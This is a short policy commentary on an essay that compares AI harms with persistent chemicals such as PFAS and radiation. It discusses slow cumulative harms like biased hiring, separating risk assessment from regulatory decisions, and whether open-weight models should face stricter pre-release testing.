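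*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with PFAS and radiation because some of its harms may build up slowly. A hiring program that ranks certain applicants a little lower each time could damage many careers without causing any single obvious injury. It might be impossible to say which applicants would otherwise have got the job, just as it can be impossible to say which cases of a common cancer were caused by a chemical. Tests before release are unlikely to reveal such effects, so regulators would need long-term data on the people exposed.

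The essay also recommends, as a 1983 report for the US government did for chemicals, that scientists estimate how large a risk is and how sure they are, and that officials then decide whether to accept it. AI developers now usually do both, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the choice of test determined the conclusion. Separating the two tasks would make that choice easier to challenge, but would not remove politics from it. In 2025, President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider its long-standing assumption that even a tiny dose of radiation adds some risk. The campaigner Ralph Nader worried that ever more refined measurements could become a permanent excuse for delay, and the EPA's long struggle to regulate existing chemicals suggests that his concern had some basis.

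The comparison with persistent chemicals works best for open-weight models. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers far faster than the FDA could collect bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide, but it cannot recall downloaded copies. REACH lets regulators classify a chemical as a substance of very high concern if it breaks down extremely slowly and builds up strongly in living things, even without proof that it is toxic. An AI law could similarly require stricter tests before a developer published the weights of a very capable model, because publication cannot be undone.

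The case for restricting open weights is weaker than the case for restricting PFAS. Old models fall out of use as better ones appear, and a copy does nothing unless someone runs it. Open weights also let independent researchers look for faults without the developer's permission, and a ban on publishing them would prevent this. Restricting a system that produces text can also raise questions of free expression, which restricting industrial chemicals does not.
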